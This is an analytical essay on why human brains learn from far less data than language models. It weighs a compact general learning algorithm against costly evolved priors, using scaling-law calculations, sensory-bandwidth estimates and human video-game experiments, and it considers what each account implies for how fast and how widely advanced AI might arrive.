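# Why brains learn from so little data: observations that would tell a simple algorithm from costly evolved priors

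## Two explanations of the brain's learning efficiency

People learn to talk, drive and do paid work from so little data that a current AI system trained on the same amount would be close to useless. Data efficiency, which much of the literature calls "sample efficiency", is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Almost nobody disputes that people are far more data-efficient than large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but researchers disagree about why. Some think the brain runs a short, general learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. Others think most of the advantage comes from useful structure that natural selection built into the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, and that anyone who wants the same advantage in a machine must pay to develop a substitute. The two views lead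 to quite different expectations about who could build data-efficient AI and how suddenly it could arrive.

### The gap in numbers

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set most of these in a long first phase called pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right answers more probable.

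Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Estimates that stop at early adolescence come to about 100 million words. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, but that is right only at the top of the range. At 30 trillion tokens, the difference is 150,000-fold. The argument is much the same with either figure.

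Similarly, a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Patel estimates that even if all sixteen preceding years of physical experience count as training data, the total is three or four orders of magnitude less than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving models.

Arguments about learning efficiency often conflate data efficiency with compute efficiency, which is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Computation is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Developers can often trade one kind of efficiency for the other. A team short of data can run the same text through the network several times or let the system rehearse in a simulation, both of which save data by using more computation. For frontier developers, text has mostly been plentiful and chips expensive, so they have had little reason to make that trade.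 The brain's ability to learn from little data is therefore not yet evidence that an equally data-efficient machine would need few chips.

### How much does a child take in?

Words are a small part of the data that reaches a child. The best-known version of this objection is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024). LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Meta, assumed that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, a child receives about 10^15 bytes over about 16,000 waking hours in the first four years. A large text corpus contains 2 × 10^13 bytes, so by this count a four-year-old has received fifty times as much data as a language model.

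The rate is too high. It works out to 80 bits a second for each of the roughly two million fibres in the two optic nerves, well above what has been measured in animals. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, showed moving natural scenes to guinea-pig retinas and recorded from the ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Each cell sent 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on its type. The retina's roughly 100,000 ganglion cells together sent about 875,000 bits a second, and a human retina, with about a million such cells, would send about ten times that. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reviews other measurements in guinea pigs and rabbits, which range from about 2 to 21 bits a second per cell. Koch and colleagues also counted every cell as an independent channel. Neighbouring cells partly repeat one another, and a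 person's two eyes look at much the same scene, so the brain receives less distinct information than the sum over all the cells.

Ten million bits a second is therefore a reasonable round estimate for both eyes together. It is a sixteenth of LeCun's figure, and it means the four-year-old has taken in about 7 × 10^13 bytes. LeCun has since lowered his estimate to roughly the same amount. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he puts a four-year-old's visual intake and all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes each.

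Where the bits are counted makes a bigger difference than the rate per fibre. According to *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's intrinsic activity, about a million bits a second leave the retina, but only 10,000 reach layer IV of the primary visual cortex, where input from the eyes arrives. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. For example, a good player of Twenty Questions picks out one item among a million in a few seconds, which takes 20 bits. A person is awake for about 380 million seconds before the age of 18. The table compares the total each rate implies over that time with a corpus of 30 trillion tokens stored at two bytes each.

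| Where one counts | Bits per second | Total by age 18 (bits) | Compared with the text corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves, LeCun's 2024 figure | 160 million | 6 × 10^16 | about 130 times as much |
| Optic nerves, from Koch and colleagues | 10 million | 4 × 10^15 | about 8 times as much |
| Leaving the retina, from *The restless brain* | 1 million | 4 × 10^14 | slightly less |
| Layer IV of visual cortex, same source | 10,000 | 4 × 10^12 | less than a hundredth |
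| Behaviour, from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* | 10 | 4 × 10^9 | about 1/130,000 |

Patel estimates the sensory stream at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which seems irreconcilable with LeCun's estimate because the two use different units. A hundred billion tokens over 380 million seconds is about 260 tokens a second, roughly what many image models use for one small image. Each such token represents many retinal bits. None of these rates measures how much of the input a child can learn from, since one minute in a familiar room looks much like the next. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of that redundancy, so counting vision could close the gap entirely or leave most of it.

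People born blind or deaf offer a better way to approach the question than counting bits. They miss a large part of the sensory stream but, as Patel points out, grow up with the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sheer volume of sensory data makes people intelligent. It doesn't show that a mind could do without sensory data, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves about.

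### The compact-algorithm account

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that the brain learns efficiently mainly because it uses a short, general learning algorithm, which researchers could find and run with little computing power. Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform work on AI safety, believes in a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He offers the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, as an existence proof, describing it as more or less "a uniform randomly-initialized learning algorithm". "Uniform" means that one basic unit, with about six layers of cells, repeats some 100 million times, and that the same sort of tissue handles sight, speech, movement and reasoning. "Randomly-initialized" means that the connections begin at arbitrary strengths, so all the knowledge in an adult cortex is learned.

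Even if that picture of the cortex is wrong, the design of the whole brain must fit into a small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has any straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. Believers in built-in knowledge will find this the hardest part of the argument to answer, because inherited assumptions about predators and fruit trees have no obvious use in rocketry, while a general ability to work things out is useful everywhere. Byrnes makes the same point about teleoperated robots. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar model within hours, without anyone having to run a research project first.

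He also cites the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language, a full grammatical language, without having one to copy. A language model trained without any grammatical sentences would not start producing them. The example is ambiguous evidence for a general algorithm, because children who invent grammar may have a powerful all-purpose learner or may have inherited something quite specific to language.

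One objection is that with so much money at stake, somebody would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he gives some examples, such as wheels on suitcases. He adds that neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that none has yielded more than toy simulations. He takes this to mean that something important is left to find. The same decades of failure could also be a sign that the algorithm is not simple.

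Byrnes guesses that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will need "something like one consumer gaming GPU", even for training from scratch. By AGI he means a system that can do unaided the kind of thing people do, such as founding and running a large company. He also gives a figure of a thousandth of the computation that went into the language models of 2022. The two figures are roughly consistent. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, puts Google's PaLM model of that year at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousandth of that would take one top gaming card of the time, running at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP a second, about a year, or 25 such cards two weeks.

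This guess is much shakier than the rest of the account. Byrnes says he bases it largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he does not defend it in the post. He refers readers to his earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which is mostly about running a finished AGI. In it, he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming card would be enough. A commenter on that essay replied that such cards reach their rated speed only on dense blocks of multiplication, while the brain's connections are sparse, and that imitating a brain on one would take closer to 10^17 FLOP per second than 10^14. One can accept everything Byrnes says about the cortex and still think that its algorithm, however short, takes a lot of computation to run.

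### The costly-prior account

The rival account starts from the fact that data alone are not enough to determine what a learner should conclude. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The natural next number is 10, but a curve with five free parameters can pass through all four points and reach 42. To choose 10 over 42, the learner must already prefer straight lines. Such a preference is a prior, meaning anything of this kind that a learner brings to a task before seeing its data, such as built-in structure, starting weights, drives or assumptions. A learner with a good prior needs few examples. No learner does well without one, because every learning method does badly on some kind of data.

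Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, holds that "most animal behavior is not the result of clever learning algorithms" and that the genome encodes this behavior. His main argument is that animals have skills they have had little or no time to learn. A squirrel leaps between trees within months of birth, a colt walks within hours, and a newborn spider hunts before it has any experience to learn from. Cross-fostering experiments with deer mice also support this view. Closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

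Natural selection tends to favor innate ability over learning. Suppose two species end up equally capable, but one performs at 98% of its adult level from birth while the other starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. The first will drive out the second, because more of its young survive and its generations are shorter. Selection favors learning only where the environment changes too fast for inheritance to keep up, or where learning leads to a higher final level. The result is usually a mixture of innate and learned ability. For example, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces at first sight, but they must learn which face belongs to whom.

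Zador therefore describes two nested loops. The outer loop is evolution, in which natural selection changes the rules for wiring a brain over generations, scored by number of offspring. In the inner loop, a single animal adjusts its connections over its lifetime. A neural network that starts from random parameters has to accomplish in training what both loops accomplish for an animal. Comparing a model's pretraining with a human childhood therefore compares the work of both loops with the work of the inner loop alone. Zador half-seriously suggests that "supervised learning", the standard term for training on labelled examples, could be called "supervised evolution".

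Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early days, holds much the same view in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He notes that a zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth, and he does not think reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) is involved. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to start with a lot of built-in knowledge when nobody knows how to rerun evolution itself. He doubts that a single algorithm could learn everything from the internet, and says that animals don't work that way.

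In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed for transformative AI by comparison with several biological quantities. According to Epoch AI's summary, one comparison assumes that developers must match all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra supposed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any moment, each computing on average about as much as a nematode worm, and arrived at a median of 10^41 FLOP. Another comparison counts only the computation one human brain does between birth and age 32, and has a median of 10^28 FLOP. The difference of thirteen orders of magnitude shows roughly how much the estimate depends on whether developers must reproduce the outer loop. Cotra gave the two estimates weights of 10% and 5%, and most of the remaining weight went to figures in between. Byrnes's gaming-card figure is about six orders of magnitude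 below even the smaller estimate.

Holders of the costly-prior account need not accept the 10^41 estimate. Zador, for example, expects artificial evolution to be much faster than natural evolution. Pope gives one reason in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The animals in a generation together perform many billions of learning steps, but what they learn is lost when they die, whereas an engineer can keep what an artificial system learns. Human writing may be another shortcut, since it already contains much of what people have learned about the world.

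The weakness of this account is that its best evidence, such as burrows and zebras, does little to explain how people learn programming or law. Zador is rather close to Byrnes on the abilities that set people apart. He thinks language and reason may be fairly easy to achieve once the foundations are there, finds no sign that the human brain uses any principle that a mouse's lacks, and allows that the mammalian cortex may consist of many copies of one standard circuit. Karpathy, when Patel pressed him, agreed that the genome carries learning algorithms and cannot carry the finished connections. The remaining dispute is largely about how much search it takes to find an algorithm or a prior. That is separate from its length, since a rule that fits on a page could still have taken evolution half a billion years to find.

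Patel raises a different objection. If pretraining does the job of evolution, which would justify its trillions of tokens, a pretrained model should then learn a new skill from about as little data as an educated adult needs. Instead, he reports, each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write sample answers and marking schemes, and the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task that a student would practise once or twice. This poor marginal data efficiency, meaning the large amount of extra data a trained model needs for one more skill, is probably the most awkward fact for anyone who wants to explain the whole gap by evolution. But pretrained models can also learn a new pattern from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters, which weakens the objection. Karpathy counts this ability among the main products of pretraining. However,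 models are bad at turning such quick learning into a lasting skill.

### Positions in between

According to Patel, Adam Marblestone thinks the most important thing evolution produced in the brain was its loss functions, which determine what counts as an error or a success. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval are examples. A child with the right drives attends to useful things and learns more from each hour, even if the learning rule is ordinary and the connections start out blank. Whether this supports the simple-algorithm or the evolved-priors explanation depends on how hard the drives are to reproduce. An engineer can write a reward for novelty in a line or two of code, but social instincts that selection has tuned over many thousands of generations may be much harder to replace.

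Others put the advantage down to size. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, while Patel puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, and larger models do learn more from each token. The formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 for their Chinchilla model shows how much more:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the model's prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, E a floor that no model gets below, and the other letters are fitted constants. If a developer divides a fixed computing budget optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term equals β/α times the data term. If N then grows without limit, the parameter term vanishes. The data term can rise by a factor of 1 + β/α before the error returns to its earlier value, so the model can reach that error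 with (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data. With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that is about 8.5. Patel rounds it to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve. For text alone he seems to be right, because a factor of ten would only reduce the gap from 150,000 to 15,000. But the formula describes one family of networks, at sizes far below 100 trillion parameters, and treating a synapse as a parameter is a guess. Size could still matter a great deal in combination with something else.

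LeCun is harder to classify. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he calls human intelligence very specialised and says it evolved because it was useful for survival, which sounds like Zador. He also thinks the field needs a few conceptual breakthroughs and cannot progress only by scaling up what it has, which sounds like Byrnes. But he dismisses the idea that ten people working in secret could succeed, because he thinks a problem this hard takes an entire scientific community.

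### What it means for takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from AI of modest importance to AI far beyond human ability, and forecasters ask how fast it will go and how many actors will take part. If the compact-algorithm account is right and the algorithm also needs little computation to run, a small group with ordinary hardware could find the missing idea, and other people's spending and products would give little warning. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train such a system, so governments would gain only a little from knowing where the large data centres are. If the costly-prior account is right, developers have to build up the missing priors gradually through data, computation and research, and their progress should show up in budgets and test scores well before the end. Mixed cases are at least as plausible. A simple algorithm that needs a data centre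 could arrive suddenly, but very few actors would have it. A prior that was expensive to find could be copied for almost nothing once someone published it or stole it.

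## How an observation can favour one explanation

Much of this debate treats two questions as one. The first is how long the brain's recipe is, meaning how much text it would take to write down everything about a newborn brain that lets it learn so well. The second is how much work is needed to find that recipe. Evidence about length is much easier to get, and people on both sides tend to use it as though it also answered the second question.

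### What the size of the genome shows

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it holds at most about 1 GB. Zador compares this with the space a full wiring diagram would need. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes 37 bits, and the brain has about 10^14 connections, so a list of their targets would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly half a million times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a full list of its connections.

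In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses the same mismatch to argue that evolution was not the brain's pretraining. Frontier models take up terabytes, while only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins. He thinks evolution found something more like good hyperparameters (training settings, such as the size of each adjustment) and good loss functions, and that the equivalent of parameter training happens within a lifetime.

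He is right that nobody inherits a file of trained parameters. But a gigabyte is about a thousand long novels, enough to hold far more than a few settings, and a short set of rules can also specify a large network that already works. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, using a network of 600,000 connections that reads handwritten digits. They trained a second network, with only about 2,000 parameters, to act as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one returned the strength of the connection between them. A large network wired this way read 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. On colour photographs, a genome 92 times smaller than its network gave 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% after full training.

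So a small genome can carry a strong prior. It is less clear whether such a prior also speeds up later learning. The photograph networks started from a higher score but then improved along the same curve as networks that started from random connections. The digit genome slowed the network down when it had to learn to recognise clothes, but the early layers of the photograph genome helped with house numbers.

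The same experiment is a small example of how a short genome can take a lot of computation to find. The finished genome had only 2,000 numbers, but the team had to train the full network repeatedly to find them.

A short answer can take a very long search to find. A 128-bit encryption key fits in 16 bytes, yet someone guessing whole keys would need about 10^38 attempts, because a key with 127 correct bits still doesn't work. If the lock gave feedback on each bit separately, 128 guesses would be enough. The length of the search depends mostly on whether partly right answers work better than wrong ones, and we can tell almost nothing about that from the length of the answer.

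Evolution searched for hundreds of millions of years over what Zador calls "countless quadrillions of individuals". It is hard to estimate from this how much effort engineers would need. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note on the room left for improvement, describes evolution as a blind search. Engineers can calculate which way to adjust each parameter, and they can look at a working brain. Zador expects new mapping tools to reveal the details of cortical wiring fairly soon. However, evolution tested each design on whole lives in the real world, and developers can't easily get that kind of feedback. Engineers could therefore need far less effort than evolution did and still need a great deal.

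Length and search cost together allow four combinations:

| The brain's recipe | How someone would find it | Chance of a sudden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Short and cheap to find | A small group has the right idea and tests it on modest hardware | High, with little warning |
| Short and costly to find | Large organisations search for years, and one of them succeeds | High at the end, though the spending is visible beforehand; copies then spread quickly |
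| Long and cheap to find | Developers extract many priors from data that already exists, such as text and video | Low; many groups improve together |
| Long and costly to find | Developers build up priors one domain at a time | Low; a few rich developers lead, and their progress is visible |

The compact-algorithm account requires a recipe that is short, easy to find and needs little compute to run. The costly-prior account also allows a short recipe, as long as it is hard to find. Evidence that the recipe is short, such as the size of the genome or the repeating structure of the cortex, therefore supports Byrnes's side less than it first appears to. It counts against long recipes, but it can't distinguish a recipe that someone in a basement could find by luck from one that a company with a hundred data centres would need ten years to find.

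### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. To use it, one takes the odds between the hypotheses before the observation and multiplies them by the ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{first hypothesis})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{second hypothesis})}$$

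Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives the compact-algorithm account a 30% chance of being right and the costly-prior account 70%. A small laboratory then announces a very data-efficient system. If such an announcement had a 50% chance of happening by now under the compact-algorithm account and a 10% chance under the costly-prior account, the likelihood ratio is 5. Multiplying the old odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, by 5 gives new odds of 2.14, so the compact-algorithm account now has a probability of about 68%.

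The lack of an announcement is also evidence, but weaker. On the same numbers, it has a 50% chance under the compact-algorithm account and a 90% chance under its rival, so the probability of the compact-algorithm account falls from 30% to about 19%.

An observation that both accounts make equally probable has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's mind about which account is right, however striking it is. This is nearly true of the huge gap in data efficiency between people and language models. Both accounts were proposed to explain that gap, so it does little to favour either over the other.

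A ratio that seems to favour one explanation can mislead if it leaves out a third. Suppose the 70% covered two explanations, with 40% for the costly-prior account and 30% for the view that brains do well because they are very large. Suppose also that the announcement is as probable under the size explanation as under the compact-algorithm account, perhaps because the laboratory trained an unusually large network on little data.

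| Explanation (invented numbers) | Before | Chance of the announcement | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact algorithm | 30% | 50% | 15% | 44% |
| Costly prior | 40% | 10% | 4% | 12% |
| Size | 30% | 50% | 15% | 44% |

The compact-algorithm account now rises to only 44%, instead of the earlier 68%. The announcement still counts heavily against the costly-prior account, but it doesn't distinguish the compact-algorithm account from the size explanation, and those two have very different consequences. An observer who had never thought of the size explanation would have been far too confident in the compact-algorithm account.

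We can multiply the likelihood ratios from several observations only if the observations are independent given each hypothesis. Results from three laboratories that build on the same published trick are closer to one observation than to three.

### Could the brain's size explain the gap?

How much data greater size could save follows from the Chinchilla formula, published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

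$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Training takes about 6 FLOPs for each parameter on each token, so a fixed budget fixes the product of N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of tokens. At the best split of the budget, moving slightly more of it to parameters can't lower the error L. Raising N by 1% shrinks the parameter term by about α%, while the matching 1% cut in D increases the data term by about β%. The two changes must cancel, so

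$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model has no parameter term, so it can reach the same error with (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data, or about 8.5 times less with the original constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from a published graph and found that those constants were slightly wrong because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants give about 7.1. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, refitted the same family of runs by another method, and their constants give about 6.2.

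The formula also assumes that parameters and data affect the error separately. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that raising both together lowers the error more than the separate effects would suggest. Their formula raises the sum of the two terms to a power. Two models with equal error must still have equal sums, so the power drops out and the expression for the saving stays the same. The team fitted both formulas to two large sets of runs, Farseer and their own. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, provide another set of constants, from models of up to 600 million parameters.

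| Source of the constants | α | β | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Czech and colleagues | 0.351 | 0.459 | 6.2 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs, separate terms | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Same runs, interacting terms | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
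| Videau and colleagues, own runs, separate terms | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8 times |
| Same runs, interacting terms | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

None of these is close to the 150,000-fold gap in text. With equal exponents, the formula gives 150,000 only if both are about 0.06, a quarter of the smallest β in the table. But if a child's visual experience counts as data and closes most of the gap, a factor of 8 could be a large part of what remains.

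The factor depends on the model's starting size and how much data it was trained on. Many developers train small models on far more data than the best split would give them, since small models are cheaper to run afterwards. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, the corrected constants imply that infinite size would cut the data needed by a factor of about 175. The model would still need about 90 billion tokens, some 450 times as many as a person takes in by adulthood. For Patel's estimate of a frontier model, with 5 trillion parameters and an assumed 30 trillion tokens, the factor is only about 5.

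### How far to trust the formula

A brain is far outside the range of the data behind these fits. The original runs used networks of up to about 16 billion parameters, all of them transformers, the design on which nearly all language models are based. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the formula also assumes every training token is new to the model. But people go over the same material many times.

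The brain's ratio of data to size is even further from that of the networks used to fit the formula. If a synapse counts as a parameter, a person with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens of language has about two millionths of a token per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for only five runs, which had the fewest tokens per parameter, all under 0.4. Some of these had errors up to 70% higher than other networks with similar compute budgets. Nobody knows why they did so badly, but their ratios are the closest to a brain's, and they suggest that the formula predicts too low an error for very large networks trained on little data.

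Even within one design, long extrapolations are unreliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for alternative constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended the curves to 300 times the computation of the largest run. The predicted computation needed to reach a given error differed between these fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. A figure of 8.5 for infinite size requires a much longer extrapolation.

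Kim and colleagues came closest to testing the case directly. They trained networks on 200 million tokens, the same as Patel's figure for a person. With the usual settings, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million because it fitted the quirks of its small training set. Penalising large parameters up to about 30 times more strongly than usual prevented this, and bigger networks then did steadily better. They estimate that an infinitely large network trained this way would need 2.29 times less data than the best ordinary one. That is lower than the figures in the table partly because their ordinary networks were already oversized and saw the data several times.

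The penalty also changed how much a larger network gained from the same data. The formula can't rule out that a brain-sized network with a different learning rule would gain far more than any of these fits imply. But then the learning rule would explain much of the gain, and the dispute would remain unresolved.

### More computation for each example

The other main rival explanation is that brains need less data because they do more computation on each experience. A learner can replay old experiences, plan by imagining the results of possible actions before choosing one, or generate synthetic data to practise on. A program that has learned the rules of a video game from two hours of play can practise for a thousand hours inside its own model of the game.

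For language models, the exchange has diminishing returns. Qin and colleagues replace D in the Chinchilla formula with

$$D + \eta D'$$

where D′ stands for the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η, between 0 and 1, for what each is worth compared with a fresh one. In their experiments, η fell as D′ grew, so the total benefit levelled off. For a network of 600 million parameters with 20 fresh tokens for each, their constants imply that endless repetition makes a corpus worth about five times its real size. The limit is lower for larger networks, so a developer can't simply multiply this saving by the one from size.

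Synthetic text from another model may go further. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that one team got its best results when rephrased text made up about 30% of the mixture. Rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. Another team used a model of 123 billion parameters to write mathematical material, and the gains levelled off near 300 billion tokens. In both cases the model that wrote the text had itself learned from a huge corpus, so some of the apparent saving in data comes from that corpus.

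The brain may use more computation on each example than a language model does. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. Spread over 200 million tokens, that is 5 × 10^15 FLOP per token, some 170 times the roughly 3 × 10^13 used by a model with 5 trillion parameters. Most of the brain's computation, though, goes to seeing, moving and everything else a body does. Over its whole training, the model would use about 9 × 10^26 FLOP on 30 trillion tokens, 900 times the brain's total.

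If those figures are right, the brain uses less data and less total computation than the model, so trading one for the other can't explain both. A better algorithm or a better prior has to explain the difference. That holds even on a much higher estimate of the brain's computation. A commenter on Byrnes's essay about hardware estimated that imitating a brain would take closer to 10^17 FLOP per second than 10^14. Over thirty years, 10^17 FLOP per second would come to about 10^26 FLOP, still about a ninth of the model's total.

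Time is another difficulty for this explanation. Someone absorbed in replaying yesterday's argument takes in little of what is happening around them, so rehearsal takes time away from new experience. To get thousands of practice runs out of each event, the brain would have to rehearse much faster than real time, or without attention. Some replay in sleeping rats does run faster than the original experience, but that falls far short of evidence for a factor of thousands.

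This explanation has much the same consequences for forecasting as a large network would. Data-efficient AI would be possible without a major discovery, but it would need a lot of hardware, and its developers would be easy to find.

### What each account predicts

The table lists the result we should expect from each kind of observation if a single explanation accounted for most of brains' ability to learn from little data. "Extra computation" means more computation for each example.

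| Observation | Compact algorithm | Costly prior | Size | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers remove familiar cues from a task | People still learn far faster than machines | People lose most of their lead | People keep much of their lead | People keep their lead if they have time to think and rehearse |
| Researchers build human-like priors into a machine | A modest gain | A large gain on tasks that fit the priors | A modest gain unless the network also grows | A modest gain unless the machine also practises more |
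| A small laboratory matches the frontier | Plausible from scratch, on little data and hardware | Improbable unless it copies priors from a larger developer's model | Improbable without a very large network | Improbable without a large computing budget |
| Neuroscientists find a simple learning rule in the cortex | The rule works well on a computer across many unrelated tasks | The rule does poorly without the brain's innate wiring and drives | The rule looks ordinary in small networks | The rule depends on heavy replay or planning |
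| Scores change on data-efficiency benchmarks | A long plateau, then a jump from one idea | Many small gains, often limited to one domain | Smooth gains as networks grow | Smooth gains as computation per example grows, then a plateau |

The table's entries are tendencies, and several are arguable. For example, four or five research groups might each find one piece of a compact algorithm, and benchmark scores would then rise in steps that look much like ordinary progress.

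The costly-prior column's prediction is least certain in the benchmark row. If evolution's priors form a long list, developers should acquire them gradually. But if they amount to a short recipe that took an enormous search to find, scores could stay flat for years while a large company runs that search, and then jump. From outside, this would look like the jump that the compact-algorithm account predicts. To distinguish the two, an observer would need to know how much the company spent on the search, which is usually recorded in its accounts but not in its paper.

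## Experiments that remove or install prior knowledge

The most direct way to measure what priors contribute is to change them and see how fast the learner learns afterwards. Researchers can disguise a task so that people's usual assumptions no longer help, or give a machine some of those assumptions. The effort needed to produce each prior also matters. If a team closed much of the gap between machines and people with a prior that took a few months to write, priors would clearly be important, but the result would count against the idea that they are hard to produce.

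### Video games without the familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) first tested people on a small platform game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people, playing without instructions, finished it in just under a minute with about 3,000 inputs. The team then redrew the game with unfamiliar textures, and another forty people needed two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement-learning program that started with no prior knowledge took about 4 million inputs on either version. The program therefore needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people did on the original version and about 600 times as many on the redrawn one.

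For the main experiment, the team built a larger game in which the player must fetch a key and carry it to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. A different group of 120 people played each version. The layout and shortest route were always the same. The versions differed only in what the player could tell by looking, except for one that changed how ladders work.

| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths | Different positions visited |
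|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space is textured, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
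| Plain blocks sit among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues are missing at once | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players went to the key first. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could solve it only by memorising it. So many gave up that the team raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

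Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most general expectations matter most, namely that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it seems, because they hid the general cues only when more specific ones were already hidden. Replacing the objects with plain blocks added 2.5 minutes, and surrounding the blocks with decoys added another 3.4. The decoys therefore had the larger effect in minutes but the smaller one in proportion, since the plain blocks slowed people by a factor of 2.4 and the decoys by a further factor of 1.8.

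The larger game was too hard for the learning program, so we can only estimate roughly how much of the human lead these cues explain, by combining results from the two games. Hiding all the visual cues slowed people about 11-fold in the larger game. If it slowed them as much in the smaller game, people would still be about 120 times as data-efficient as the program. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the cues would account for about a third of the gap.

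Priors probably account for a larger share than this. Players of the hardest version still knew that things fall down, that the left key moves them left and that games have goals. They could also see well and find their way around a space. When the team also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, its members found the game extremely hard to finish, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The average of 20 minutes may also be too low, since nobody could play for more than 30 and many people quit. On the other hand, the comparison is with a learning program from 2017, and later programs need much less play.

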